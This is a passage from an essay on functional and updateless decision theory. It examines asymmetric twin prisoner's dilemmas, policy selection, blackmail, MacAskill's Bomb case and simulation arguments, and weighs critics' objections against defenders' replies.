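She finds the best policy even if she considers one observation at a time. Taking only B is better when B is full, and taking both is better when B is empty, whatever she would do in the other case. Considering observations separately causes difficulties when the best output for one depends on the output for another.

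### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives an example meant to show such a difficulty. Someone copies a deterministic agent and has the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A random draw makes one copy the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her role, and they cannot communicate.

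| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

When copies play the ordinary version of this game, both receive the same input. Each FDT agent knows that her twin will do whatever she does, so she cooperates. Here the guard's act is the function's output for "guard" and the inmate's is its output for "inmate". A function can return "cooperate" for one input and "defect" for the other without contradiction, so the post concludes that neither output depends on the other.

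An FDT agent who finds that she is the guard therefore varies the output for "guard" and leaves the output for "inmate" fixed. If the inmate cooperates, the guard gets 6 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the inmate defects, the guard gets 0 by defecting and −4 by cooperating. She defects, and the inmate defects for the same reason, so the guard gets 0 and the inmate gets −1. If the agent had chosen a policy of cooperating in either role, they would have received 4 and 3. The post concludes that someone who expected to play this game would not want to be an FDT agent.

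The argument has a gap. The post assumes that FDT evaluates outcomes without updating, but it then compares only the guard's payoffs. An agent who has not updated gives herself an even chance of being in either role. If she is the inmate, she is facing a copy of herself who acts on the function's output for "guard". That output therefore affects her payoff in both roles, and its value to her on the prior is the average of what the guard and the inmate receive:

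| | Output for "guard": cooperate | Output for "guard": defect |
|---|---|---|
| Output for "inmate": cooperate | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Output for "inmate": defect | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Cooperating in either role, guard or inmate, is now better whatever the output for the other role is. An agent who varies one output at a time therefore cooperates in both roles, as long as she uses her prior.

She also defects if she chooses a policy after updating on her role. A guard who cares only about the guard's payoff prefers the policy "defect as the guard, cooperate as the inmate", which would give her 6. The inmate prefers the reverse, so both defect. With these payoffs, updating on the role causes mutual defection whether the players choose actions or policies.

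The choice does matter with harsher payoffs. Suppose the payoff for cooperating with a defector is 4 lower in either role, so the inmate gets −9 and the guard gets −8. The average payoff when only one of them cooperates falls from 0.5 to −1.5. The best output for "guard" is then whatever the output for "inmate" is, since both cooperating (3.5) and both defecting (−0.5) are better than only one cooperating (−1.5).

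An agent who considers one output at a time might then settle on cooperating in both roles or defecting in both, depending on what she expects herself to do in the other role. If she compares all four policies, she finds that cooperating in both roles is best.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, another online post, recommends that the agent both choose a policy and do so as if she did not know which player she was. The game with two roles then becomes symmetric, and her choice of policy determines what both players do. The post compares this approach to the work of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, who asked what social arrangements people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

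### From UDT 1 to UDT 1.1

Dai switched to policies because of a simpler coordination problem. Someone copies an agent, tells one copy "1" and the other "2", and asks each to choose A or B. If the copies choose different letters, each wins $10; otherwise they win nothing. Both copies want the same outcome, so it does not matter whose payoff the agent counts.

Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1, gives this rule for an observation o:

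choice(o) = the action a that maximises E(U | choice(o) = a).

The copy who sees "1" has to choose between A and B for that input alone. The copies win only if they pick different letters. If she thinks the other copy is equally likely to pick either letter, A and B each have an expected value of $5. If her function breaks the tie alphabetically, both copies choose A and win nothing.

UDT 1.1, the revised theory, searches over policies:

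π* = the policy π that maximises E(U | π* = π), and choice(o) = π*(o).

The policies "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are each worth $10, and always choosing the same letter is worth nothing. The two good policies still tie, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same search, break the tie in the same way and so arrive at the same policy. Each copy then applies that policy to her own number, so they choose different letters.

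A UDT 1 agent could also succeed if she were already confident that she would choose B on seeing "2", because she would then choose A on seeing "1". But she needs to get this belief from somewhere, and the opposite belief would work just as well. A UDT 1.1 agent needs neither belief before she starts.

Dai's example is a better argument for policies than the original guard and inmate game. His agent does not update in either version of the theory, and only the version with policies reliably wins the prize.

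### Does choosing policies turn FDT into UDT?

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* originally concluded that an AI able to modify itself should use UDT, or something like it, instead of FDT. A commenter then pointed to the footnote in the 2017 paper and argued that simple versions of both theories have this flaw and that the same change corrects both. The post's author accepted this and added a note limiting the criticism to the formula printed in the paper. The author also suggested making the correction by adding a policy variable upstream of all the function's outputs and having the agent set that variable instead.

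FDT's proponents therefore already favoured this correction. But it makes FDT very similar to UDT 1.1, since an agent following either theory would now choose a policy using her prior. It leaves open how she should work out what depends on her policy.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* distinguishes two ways for an agent to evaluate a policy. She can set the policy in a graph of logical dependence, as in the 2017 paper, or use conditional probabilities, asking what she would expect if she learned that her function returned that policy. The post treats both as forms of UDT 1.1 and suggests that Dai originally had conditional probabilities in mind. On this classification, an FDT agent who chooses policies follows one form of UDT 1.1. The footnote repairs FDT, but it leaves no difference between FDT and UDT 1.1 in how they treat observations or policies.

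### Are the two outputs linked anyway?

The guard and the inmate are in almost identical positions, so it might seem strange to treat their choices as independent. The guard's payoffs are the inmate's plus 1. Subtracting 1 from each of the guard's payoffs gives both players the same table without changing which act has the higher expected utility. If the agent removed this difference before applying her decision function, both copies would give the function the same input. They would then cooperate for the same reason as in the ordinary game, even if they had updated on their roles.

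The 2017 formula does not include this step. Its x is everything the agent has observed, so even two copies in rooms of different colours would have different inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to rely on something like this step in their example of Fiona, who is deciding whether to go to the gym. They argue that if her decision this week does not differ in any relevant way from next week's, she should assume she will choose the same both times. But she will have observed more by next week, so under a strict reading of the formula the two choices are outputs for different inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares do not give a general rule for which differences are relevant.

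The outputs for "guard" and "inmate" might also be connected more loosely, by both depending on some deeper computation, so that learning one would be evidence about the other. The 2025 post on asymmetric games argues that this would not help an FDT agent, because the do operator cuts the arrows leading into the variable she sets. When she changes the output for "guard", the deeper computation stays the same, and so does the output for "inmate".

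*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues for using conditional probabilities instead of the do operator, to preserve the connection between the agents' choices. No real agent could carry out FDT's calculations exactly. Two agents would approximate them differently, perhaps because one had more computing power, so they would be running slightly different functions even in a perfectly symmetric game. With the do operator, neither would treat the other's act as depending on her own, and both would defect. Conditional probabilities would let each treat her own cooperation as evidence that the other would cooperate.

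That evidence would have to be fairly strong. Suppose the agent expects, with probability m, that the other player will make the same choice as she does, whichever she chooses. With the inmate's original payoffs, cooperating is worth 3m − 5(1 − m) and defecting is worth −m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating is better only if m is above about 71%. If the two agents' approximations were poor, or very different, m might be lower than that.

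Using conditional probabilities also has drawbacks. The post mentions Troll Bridge, a logical version of the smoking lesion problem in which an agent who conditions is usually thought to choose wrongly. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a form of FDT that uses conditional probabilities but do not adopt it, because nobody has defined what it means to condition on a false logical statement.

### Forgetting what depends on the choice

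*Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 post, returns to what an FDT agent should do with her observations. It distinguishes two definitions of the do operator. Both begin by cutting the arrows that lead into the variable the agent sets. In one, she then conditions on the new value while keeping everything else she knows. In the other, she forgets the values of all variables downstream of the one she sets before conditioning on its new value.

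For a CDT agent the definitions are equivalent. The effects of her act are in the future, so she has not observed them and has nothing to forget. An FDT agent may already have observed something that depends on her choice. In Parfit's hitchhiker, her arrival in the city depends on whether her function returns "pay". She will refuse to pay if she keeps the knowledge that she has arrived, but if she forgets it, she will recalculate her chance of being rescued for each output and pay.

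The post therefore shows that an FDT agent who has made no separate commitment will pay the driver only if her do operator removes observations that depend on her choice. This supports the non-updating reading of the 2017 formula over the updating one, at least for problems like the hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb. The post leaves open whether she should pay without such a commitment.

Forgetting only what depends on the agent's decision is also less drastic than returning to the prior. In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss does not depend on whether the agent would pay, so she would still remember that it landed tails, and she would refuse. A guard would likewise remember her role, because a random draw assigned it. The 2017 formula, by contrast, conditions on neither observation.

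The 2026 post does tell the agent never to update on observations, but for a different reason. It appeals to Sleeping Beauty, a problem in which experimenters toss a fair coin and wake someone once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She cannot remember any earlier waking. If she considers tails twice as likely as heads because it involves two wakings, and also reasons that her decision to bet on tails will apply at both, she counts the extra waking twice. She will then accept odds of 4 to 1, although she breaks even at 2 to 1. The post avoids this by having her keep her prior and count the extra waking only in the number of bets.

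With that rule added, she would pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging. If a mathematical fact replaced the coin, she would still refuse unless she also agreed to disregard some of what she had worked out by reasoning. The post allows her to update on logical arguments, at least to some extent, and acknowledges that this creates an awkward boundary between doing a sum in her head, which counts as reasoning, and reading the answer from a calculator, which counts as observation.

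The post leaves open whether the agent should cut the incoming arrows at all. She could forget the downstream facts and then simply condition on her act, as an EDT agent would. The two methods give different results if she has proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether she dies. She keeps her $10 if she cuts the arrows and burns it if she does not. The post also expresses doubt that an agent who never updates on observations could find herself in this position.

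The post also doesn't give a complete method for drawing the graph. It suggests starting with an intuitive guess about which logical facts depend on which, then checking the guess against the agent's probabilities. If the guess implies that two facts are independent once she knows a third, her probabilities should reflect that. The check is difficult when she already knows all the facts, because her probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and reveal little about how the facts are connected. She would have to reconstruct what she believed before she knew them, or measure how much the arguments for them have in common. The post suggests both approaches but doesn't fully work out either.

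## The hindsight objection and the Bomb case

An agent who keeps using her prior after learning her situation will sometimes accept a loss she can foresee and easily avoid. FDT's critics think this is absurd. In their view, she is justifying a harmful act by appealing to how her situation might have turned out, when she already knows how it did.

### Blackmail and the leg

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes an agent who has done something that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses, because the blackmailer would probably have left her alone if he had predicted a refusal. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant when she is already being blackmailed.

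He adds that the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will respond but not infallible, so the blackmailer may occasionally approach someone who will refuse. The agent is also certain that nothing like this will happen to her again, so deterring future blackmailers gives her no reason to refuse.

As in Fiona's case, an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If ruin is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, she pays the dollar unless the chance that he wrongly expects a refuser to pay is below one in a million.

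Schwarz also finds it odd that the FDT agent credits refusing with outcomes in which she never refuses. She rates refusing highly because of the scenarios in which nobody blackmails her, where she has nothing to refuse.

The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a more gruesome case in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time simulates one man to find out whether, thirty years after waking, he would painfully cut off his own leg for no benefit. It wakes him only if it predicts that he would. He has now been awake for thirty years and must decide whether to cut off his leg.

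Suppose being awake is worth 100 to him and keeping his leg is worth 20. On the prior, being someone who would cut it off has an expected value of 0.999 × (100 − 20) = 79.92, compared with 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 for being someone who would keep it. An FDT agent who uses his prior therefore cuts off his leg. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he cannot make himself any more likely to be awake, because he already knows that he is.

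An FDT agent suffers the loss far more often in the leg case than in the blackmail case. The man who would cut off his leg almost always wakes up and then has to do it, just as Parfit's hitchhiker is rescued and then has to pay the fare. The agent who would refuse the blackmailer is almost never blackmailed. Some defences of FDT rely on its followers rarely suffering the bad outcome, so they don't apply to the leg case.

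### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a case called Bomb. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if the forecast was Right, or nothing there if the forecast was Left. Only one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) of the predictor's forecasts is wrong. The predictor left a note explaining that the forecast was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

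MacAskill's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would pay should take the act that pays most.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that the bomb is in Left, so she knows that Left would kill her and Right would cost her $100.
3. Under FDT, she should take Left.
4. Therefore FDT is false.

Whether an FDT agent takes Left depends on how bad it is to burn to death. Call that loss B dollars. On the prior, an agent who would take Left loses B ÷ 10²⁴ on average, because she meets a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. An agent who would take Right loses $100. Left is therefore better unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing $10²⁶. Suppose B is $10 billion:

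| | Average cost on the prior | Cost once she has seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | A hundred-trillionth of a dollar | $10,000,000,000 |
| Take Right | $100 | $100 |

At these stakes, an FDT agent would take Right if the predictor were wrong more than once in 100 million predictions. With an error rate of one in a million, a policy of taking Left would cost $10,000 on average. Someone who relied on hindsight reasoning might still take Left.

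MacAskill says FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb in the box. Someone reasoning from hindsight would explain it this way, since the explanation leaves out how often the policy would kill her. But at the error rate MacAskill chose, the updateless agent also takes Left, so his objection applies to that agent as well as to FDT.

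Some of FDT's defenders complain that the case is persuasive because its stakes are extreme. One commenter on MacAskill's critique imagines a button that pays $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. The commenter argues that most people would not press it, although they take far greater risks for less, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the predictor's error rate.

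Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. On the prior, Left costs $10 on average and Right costs $100, so an FDT agent who sees the fine in Left still takes Left and pays $1,000, which is $900 more than Right would have cost her. The fine is much less horrifying than the bomb, and fear may explain why Bomb is so memorable, but the objection does not depend on fear.

### Does a known payoff settle the matter?

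A possible objection to Guaranteed Payoffs is that nobody should be completely certain of anything she learns from experience. MacAskill replies that on some views of evidence, an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that if she is not, a similar principle about near-certainty would serve his argument just as well. With B at $10 billion, an agent who has updated should take Right if she thinks there is more than a one in 100 million chance that the bomb is real.

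Demski rejects the principle for a different reason. He would accept a version of it for an agent whose prior already makes her certain of everything. If the problem were only a choice between a bomb in Left and a $100 charge for Right, an FDT agent would take Right too. CDT and EDT agents treat Bomb as if it were that problem, because they discard every possibility in which Left is empty. Demski holds that those possibilities are part of the problem, because MacAskill had to mention them to describe it.

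In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he supports this by proposing that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite procedure that reliably puts agents into it. He calls this procedure the problem's "construction" and says agents should be judged by how well they do under it. Suppose the predictor in Bomb deals with 10²⁴ agents who would take Right and 10²⁴ who would take Left. The first group pays about $10²⁶ in total. In the second group, roughly one agent burns to death and the others pay nothing.

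This clear standard answers MacAskill's complaint that FDT's defenders never say which measure of success they mean, but it does not answer his question about what the agent in front of the bomb should do. Bentham's Bulldog says it is irrelevant that the case is rare, because a theory of rational choice has to get rare cases right too.

Demski compares the agent with a gambler who accepted a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and lost. It would be silly for her to complain that the bet looks irrational now that she knows the result. He thinks complaining about the bomb is equally silly. But unlike the gambler, who has nothing left to decide, the agent in Bomb can still take Right.

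Another commenter offers a closer comparison. A predictor proposes a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1. Either side can back out after the toss, and the predictor will pay only if it forecasts that you would pay if you lost. If you would, the bet is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 to you. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you back out when you lose, so the predictor never pays you when you win.

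This gambler still has a choice. But her bet has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with smaller stakes, and anyone who would refuse to give Omega $100 will also keep the dollar. The example illustrates prior-optimality clearly but gives opponents of the principle no new reason to accept it.

Some commenters take Parfit's hitchhiker as a counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs, since a mind-reading driver would leave followers of the principle in the desert. The critics agree that it would be useful to be someone who pays, but they deny that this makes paying rational. Schwarz concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement about blackmail from neutral premises.

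Demski also applies his point about subgame-optimality to Bomb, which he treats as a game with one player. Taking Right is the best move once the player has seen the bomb, but taking Left is part of the best strategy for the whole game, and UDT requires only that. One attraction of this approach is that it doesn't have to explain what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output.

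In a standard game tree, the probabilities of chance events are fixed, but in the Bomb case the probability of a bomb depends on what the player would do. The tree therefore has to include the simulation's choice as an earlier move by the same player, who cannot tell which of the two moves she is making.

Game theorists do not count a point in the tree as the start of a subgame if the player cannot tell that she has reached it. If the tree is drawn this way, subgame-optimality does not require her to take Right. But she also does not know that she is facing a real bomb, so MacAskill's second premise would be false.

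### What the simulation saw

MacAskill says that the predictor simulated the agent, but he does not say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that the answer changes what the agent should do. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. The real agent's response to a bomb then played no part in the prediction, so if she sees a bomb, the predictor has made a rare mistake. She loses nothing by having a policy of taking Right when she sees one.

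If the simulation saw a bomb, her response to a bomb is exactly what the predictor was testing. The average costs of two policies, with B at $10 billion, are:

| Policy | Simulation saw no bomb | Simulation saw a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb | $10⁻²² | About $100 |
| Take Left in either case | $10⁻¹⁴ | $10⁻¹⁴ |

The upper policy, which is to take Left unless there is evidence of a bomb, is better in the first version of the problem, where the simulation saw no bomb. The lower policy is better in the second version, where the simulation saw one. One of the LessWrong replies to Bentham's Bulldog suggests the upper policy as the obvious choice for an FDT agent, but this is correct only for the first version. In the second, the predictor foresees that the agent will take Right on seeing a bomb, so the predictor puts a bomb in Left and the agent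 pays $100.

The note causes a further difficulty. If the simulated agent is to see everything the real agent sees, it must see the note too. But the note reports the result of the simulation, so the predictor would have to write it before she knew the result. If she showed everyone the same note regardless of the result, the real agent would learn nothing about the bomb from it.

The predictor also cannot promise everyone an accurate forecast of what they will do after reading it. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) considers an agent who takes Right if the note says "Left" and Left if it says "Right". Any note that truthfully reports the forecast makes the forecast wrong, so a predictor with an error rate of one in 10²⁴ could hardly ever leave this agent a truthful note.

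The problem can be fixed by having the predictor simulate the agent in front of a bomb and a note saying that it predicted Right. If the simulated agent takes Right, the predictor sets up the same scene in reality. Otherwise, it leaves the real box empty and leaves no such note. The note is then always true, and an agent who would take Left sees it only if the predictor has made a mistake. This reading makes Bomb coherent, and it is the one on which an FDT agent who uses her prior takes Left. MacAskill needed to state the case more carefully, but the more careful version does not rescue FDT.

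Doubt about the predictor's accuracy matters more in practice. Suppose that, before seeing the boxes, the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is a fraud whose forecasts are wrong 10% of the time. With B at $10 billion, a policy of taking Left then costs at least 0.000001 × 0.1 × $10 billion = $1,000 on average, so the agent takes Right.

It is hard to imagine evidence that would make someone confident enough to take Left, and one commenter on the 2025 post says that the slightest doubt about the set-up makes Left too dangerous. So an FDT agent would probably never burn herself to death in this way. MacAskill can still stipulate that she is confident, or use the $1,000 fine, where a small doubt makes no difference.

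### Could she be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* challenges the premise that the agent knows she is facing a real bomb. It starts with an example called Identical Rooms. You wake in a room, and Omega tells you it tossed a fair coin to decide which of two identical rooms to put you in. You can take or leave a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should take the box, because it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what you should do if the coin landed tails is pointless, because you can't tell whether it did.

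The post argues that MacAskill makes the same mistake when he writes that the agent takes Left in full knowledge that she will burn. The simulated agent sees the same bomb and the same note as the real one. If either could tell which she was, the two might choose differently and the forecast would fail. So the agent cannot know whether she is real or simulated, and if she is simulated, taking Left harms nobody and saves her real counterpart $100.

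This argument is stronger than it first appears. Imagine 10²⁴ agents who would all take Left on seeing a bomb. The predictor simulates each of them seeing a bomb, but only about one of them will see a bomb in reality. If an agent knows she would take Left and considers herself equally likely to be having any of these experiences, simulated or real, the chance that her bomb is real is about one in 10²⁴. She can therefore update on everything she sees and still take Left, provided she cares about the real agent.

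A CDT agent could reason in a similar way. If she expects to take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation. Taking Right would then cause the predictor to plant a bomb, which her real counterpart would set off, so she sticks to Left. If she expects to take Right, real and simulated sightings of the bomb are equally common, so the chance that her bomb is real is one half. Left is then much too dangerous, so she sticks to Right. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. A CDT agent who thinks she may be a simulation can therefore end up choosing Left, but this does not show that FDT is better than CDT.

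Bentham's Bulldog has heard this reply from many functional decision theorists and gives two rejoinders. The first is that he knows he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulation is not. One of the LessWrong replies is that if a person can notice this difference and act on it, the simulation will predict his actions poorly. A good simulation would have to reason as he does, including concluding that it is conscious. Reaching that conclusion would then not show him that he was outside the simulation, unless he had some access to his own consciousness that made no difference to his reasoning.

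His other reply is that if he is the simulation, he cares about what happens to the simulation, not to a person outside it. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw makes the same point. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. A purely selfish agent should therefore take Right, even if she thinks she is almost certainly the simulation.

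This exposes a limit of updateless theories. An updateless agent assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and a history does not specify which person in it is her. She therefore cannot express a preference for "me, whichever of these I am" over an exact copy. The commenter thinks this counts against the theory as advice for humans, who seem to have such preferences, but counts less against it as a design for AI systems, whose makers need not give them any.

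The LessWrong commenter who answered the point about consciousness replies that he is not selfish in this way and would want his counterpart outside the simulation to be happy. He adds that such selfishness causes problems for other theories too. Suppose someone copies you and then offers one copy a choice between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two scoops for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish CDT agent would want whichever copy gets the choice to pick the two scoops for the other, but afterwards that copy would take the single scoop for itself.

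*Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022) makes the stronger claim that when an algorithm runs in several places, there is no further fact about which one is really you. If so, there may be no particular self for this kind of selfishness to favor. But someone can still care a great deal about whether the body she is looking out from is about to catch fire, and the argument that she may be the simulation gives her no reason to stop caring.

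A more basic difficulty is that the predictor need not run a simulation. A commenter on the 2025 post suggests that the predictor could instead examine the agent's brain and work out what the agent would do. There might then be no simulated agent looking at a bomb, and the real agent would have little reason to doubt that her bomb was real. Her choice and the prediction would still depend on the same decision function, so an FDT agent who used her prior would still take Left. Another commenter, who thinks MacAskill misapplied FDT, agrees that the theory does not require the agent to wonder whether she is in a simulation. The simulation reply can weaken the original case, but it cannot be the general justification for taking Left.

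In a 2017 exchange published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked on FDT), Soares offers a version that does not need a simulation. To predict an agent accurately, a predictor has to consider what she would do in situations that may never occur. Soares suggests that the agent should consider that she may be in one of these situations. If her choice would contradict the forecast, she ensures that the situation never arises. Critics reply that she can be unsure what she is made of but not whether she exists.

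Soares's argument works best with a perfect predictor, because an agent who would take Left can then never be in the case MacAskill describes. With an error rate of one in 10²⁴, she can be in it, and if she is, she burns to death. Soares's anonymous correspondent makes the related objection that following FDT may be best when judged in advance, but someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned.

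### Which versions of FDT take Left?

MacAskill's third premise is true of some versions of FDT and false of others. An agent who uses the updating variant recognises that the predictor's forecast depended on her decision function, but she already knows the forecast and where the bomb is, so she treats the bomb as fixed. She loses $10 billion if her function returns "Left" and $100 if it returns "Right", so she takes Right, as CDT and EDT agents do.

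An agent who uses the non-updating variant treats the contents of the box as depending on her choice, so she takes Left. An updateless agent also takes Left, as long as the simulation saw a bomb. An agent who forgot only the facts that depend on her choice would still take Left, because the bomb is one of those facts.

MacAskill has good grounds for attributing the non-updating variant to Yudkowsky and Soares. He quotes their statement that Fiona acts on the best hypothetical scenario even when this means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations".

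The updating variant might therefore look like an easy way to save FDT from his objection. It still recommends one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the agent has not seen what is in box B. But it gives up the other results that made the theory distinctive. Assuming that the predictors are accurate enough, the versions compare as follows:

| Case | Updating variant | Non-updating variant and updateless formulation |
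|---|---|---|
| Schwarz's blackmail | Pay the $1 | Refuse and face ruin |
| The leg | Keep it | Cut it off |
| Bomb | Take Right | Take Left |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | Take both boxes | Take only box B |

The updating variant of FDT pays $100 to avoid the fire in Bomb, but it takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb. An updateless agent takes only box B in transparent Newcomb, but it takes Left in Bomb and burns. This is a dilemma for anyone who wants to pay the $100 in Bomb and also leave the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb. It is not a problem for Schwarz, who would take both boxes, or for Demski, who accepts Left. But a defender of FDT cannot use the updating variant to answer Bomb and then use the updateless formulation to claim the million in transparent Newcomb.

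One might try to distinguish the cases by how likely the observations are. In transparent Newcomb, the agent who takes only box B usually sees a full box, whereas in Bomb, the agent who takes Left almost never sees a bomb. So perhaps an agent should use her prior in situations that her own choice makes likely, and update in situations that it makes unlikely.

This rule fails in Bomb. If she would take Left, a bomb is unlikely, so she should update, and then Right is better. If she would take Right, a bomb is almost certain, so she should use her prior, and then Left is better. Whichever box she would take, the rule requires her to take the other. The rule also requires the man to cut off his leg, since his willingness to do so makes it likely that he is awake.

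### Pragmatic FDT and predictors as players

A version of the theory called pragmatic FDT appeared in July 2026 as a reply to Bentham's Bulldog. Its proposer wanted to avoid both logical counterfactuals and the question of when two algorithms are the same. A pragmatic FDT agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth.
2. She looks for processes in the world that probably match her own decision-making.
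3. For each one, she finds the policy that would do best if the matching process followed it too. She allows for the chance that the match is not real, in which case the world behaves as CDT assumes.
4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats the CDT act. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

Two functions match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other. MacAskill asks whether an ordinary calculator runs the same algorithm as a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. He thinks there is no fact of the matter. The pragmatic agent does not need one, because she can turn either calculator's answers into the other's by switching the signs. She looks for matches by ordinary means, such as comparing code, trying many inputs and checking a predictor's record.

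Allowing for mistaken matches makes a large difference in Bomb. If the match is not real, taking Left in front of a bomb kills her. With B at $10 billion, she should take Left only if the chance of a mistaken match is below about one in 100 million. No ordinary test of a predictor could establish that, so pragmatic FDT would probably have her take Right. With the $1,000 fine in place of the bomb, however, a match that is just over 90% likely is enough for her to take Left. Pragmatic FDT would then still have her pay a known $1,000 to avoid a $100 charge.

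Its proposer does not make this point and defends taking Left in the case as MacAskill states it. The proposer argues that a predictor who asks what someone would do in a situation that may never occur is like another player in a game. Suppose an extortionist is considering whether to encrypt a company's data. The company can pay $100 to recover it, or refuse and suffer a huge loss. An attack that earns nothing leaves the extortionist worse off, so she attacks only companies that she expects to pay. A company that would refuse is almost always safe. Once in a trillion trillion times she misjudges it and attacks, and the company suffers the loss as a result of a policy that works in every other case.

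The comparison makes it easier to see why someone might want to be the sort of agent who takes Left. It also gives the predictor a motive, which MacAskill's predictor lacks. But the motive only explains why she spares those who would refuse. After an attack, paying still costs the company $100, and refusing still costs far more.

Standard game theory does not clearly favour refusing either. If the company is known to care only about its losses, a threat to refuse is not credible, because the company would do better to pay once the attack has happened. Real companies often refuse because they expect to be attacked again, but Schwarz and MacAskill both rule out future encounters. The account of pragmatic FDT is also unclear about extortion. In its list of applications, the agent falls back on CDT when others try to extort her by predicting her choices, and a CDT agent pays.

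The proposer concedes that critics judge the losing branch while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" does not settle who is right. On this account, Bomb belongs to an old dispute in game theory about whether to honour a commitment when keeping it is no longer beneficial.

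## Whether FDT agents end up better off

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that it performs better than its rivals in a range of dilemmas. They first reject an older test, dominance, on which one act beats another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed while the act varies, so they conclude that dominance can't be a neutral test. Their critics say that utility can't be a neutral test either, for the same reason.

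### Where the count starts

Suppose 100 FDT agents and 100 CDT agents face the transparent Newcomb problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The FDT agents here use their priors. The predictor fills box B for 99 of the FDT agents and one of the CDT agents.

| | Average for FDT agents | Average for CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the predictor deals with | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Those who see a full box | $1,000,000 (99 agents) | $1,001,000 (1 agent) |
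| Those who see an empty box | $1,000 (1 agent) | $1,000 (99 agents) |

The FDT agents are far richer overall, but only because nearly all of them see a full box. They do no better than the CDT agents among those who see a full box or among those who see an empty one. In Schwarz's version of the problem, the FDT agents take only box B even when it is empty, so the CDT agents do better in both groups.

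Blackmail follows the same pattern. The blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse sends letters to all of 10,000 agents who would pay, and they lose $10 million in total. Among 10,000 who would refuse, nine get a letter, and those nine lose $9 million. Refusers do slightly better as a group, but a refuser who gets a letter loses a thousand times as much as a payer.

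A commenter under Schwarz's post argued that situations where FDT agents do worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect and improbable if it is good. With a perfect predictor, no CDT agent sees a full box, so the FDT agents who see one have no CDT counterparts to be compared with. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gets better results across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about", though he admits he can't prove it.

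Schwarz's test gives every agent the same problems, including the full boxes and the threats, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares let the same predictors determine which problem each agent gets. Schwarz's test therefore leaves out the real effect of an agent's disposition on the problems she faces. But an agent who is already looking at the box can no longer benefit from that effect.

FDT agents sometimes do better even without avoiding a bad situation. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow, having perfectly predicted where she will be. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and surviving is worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

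A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whichever city she expects to choose, the other one looks safer. Following a procedure Joyce endorses, she lets a pseudorandom device choose Damascus 50.05% of the time and Aleppo the rest. Death can predict the device too, so she dies anyway and loses about $500 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she wouldn't pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave her a 50% chance of escaping, because she already acts as if she had that chance.

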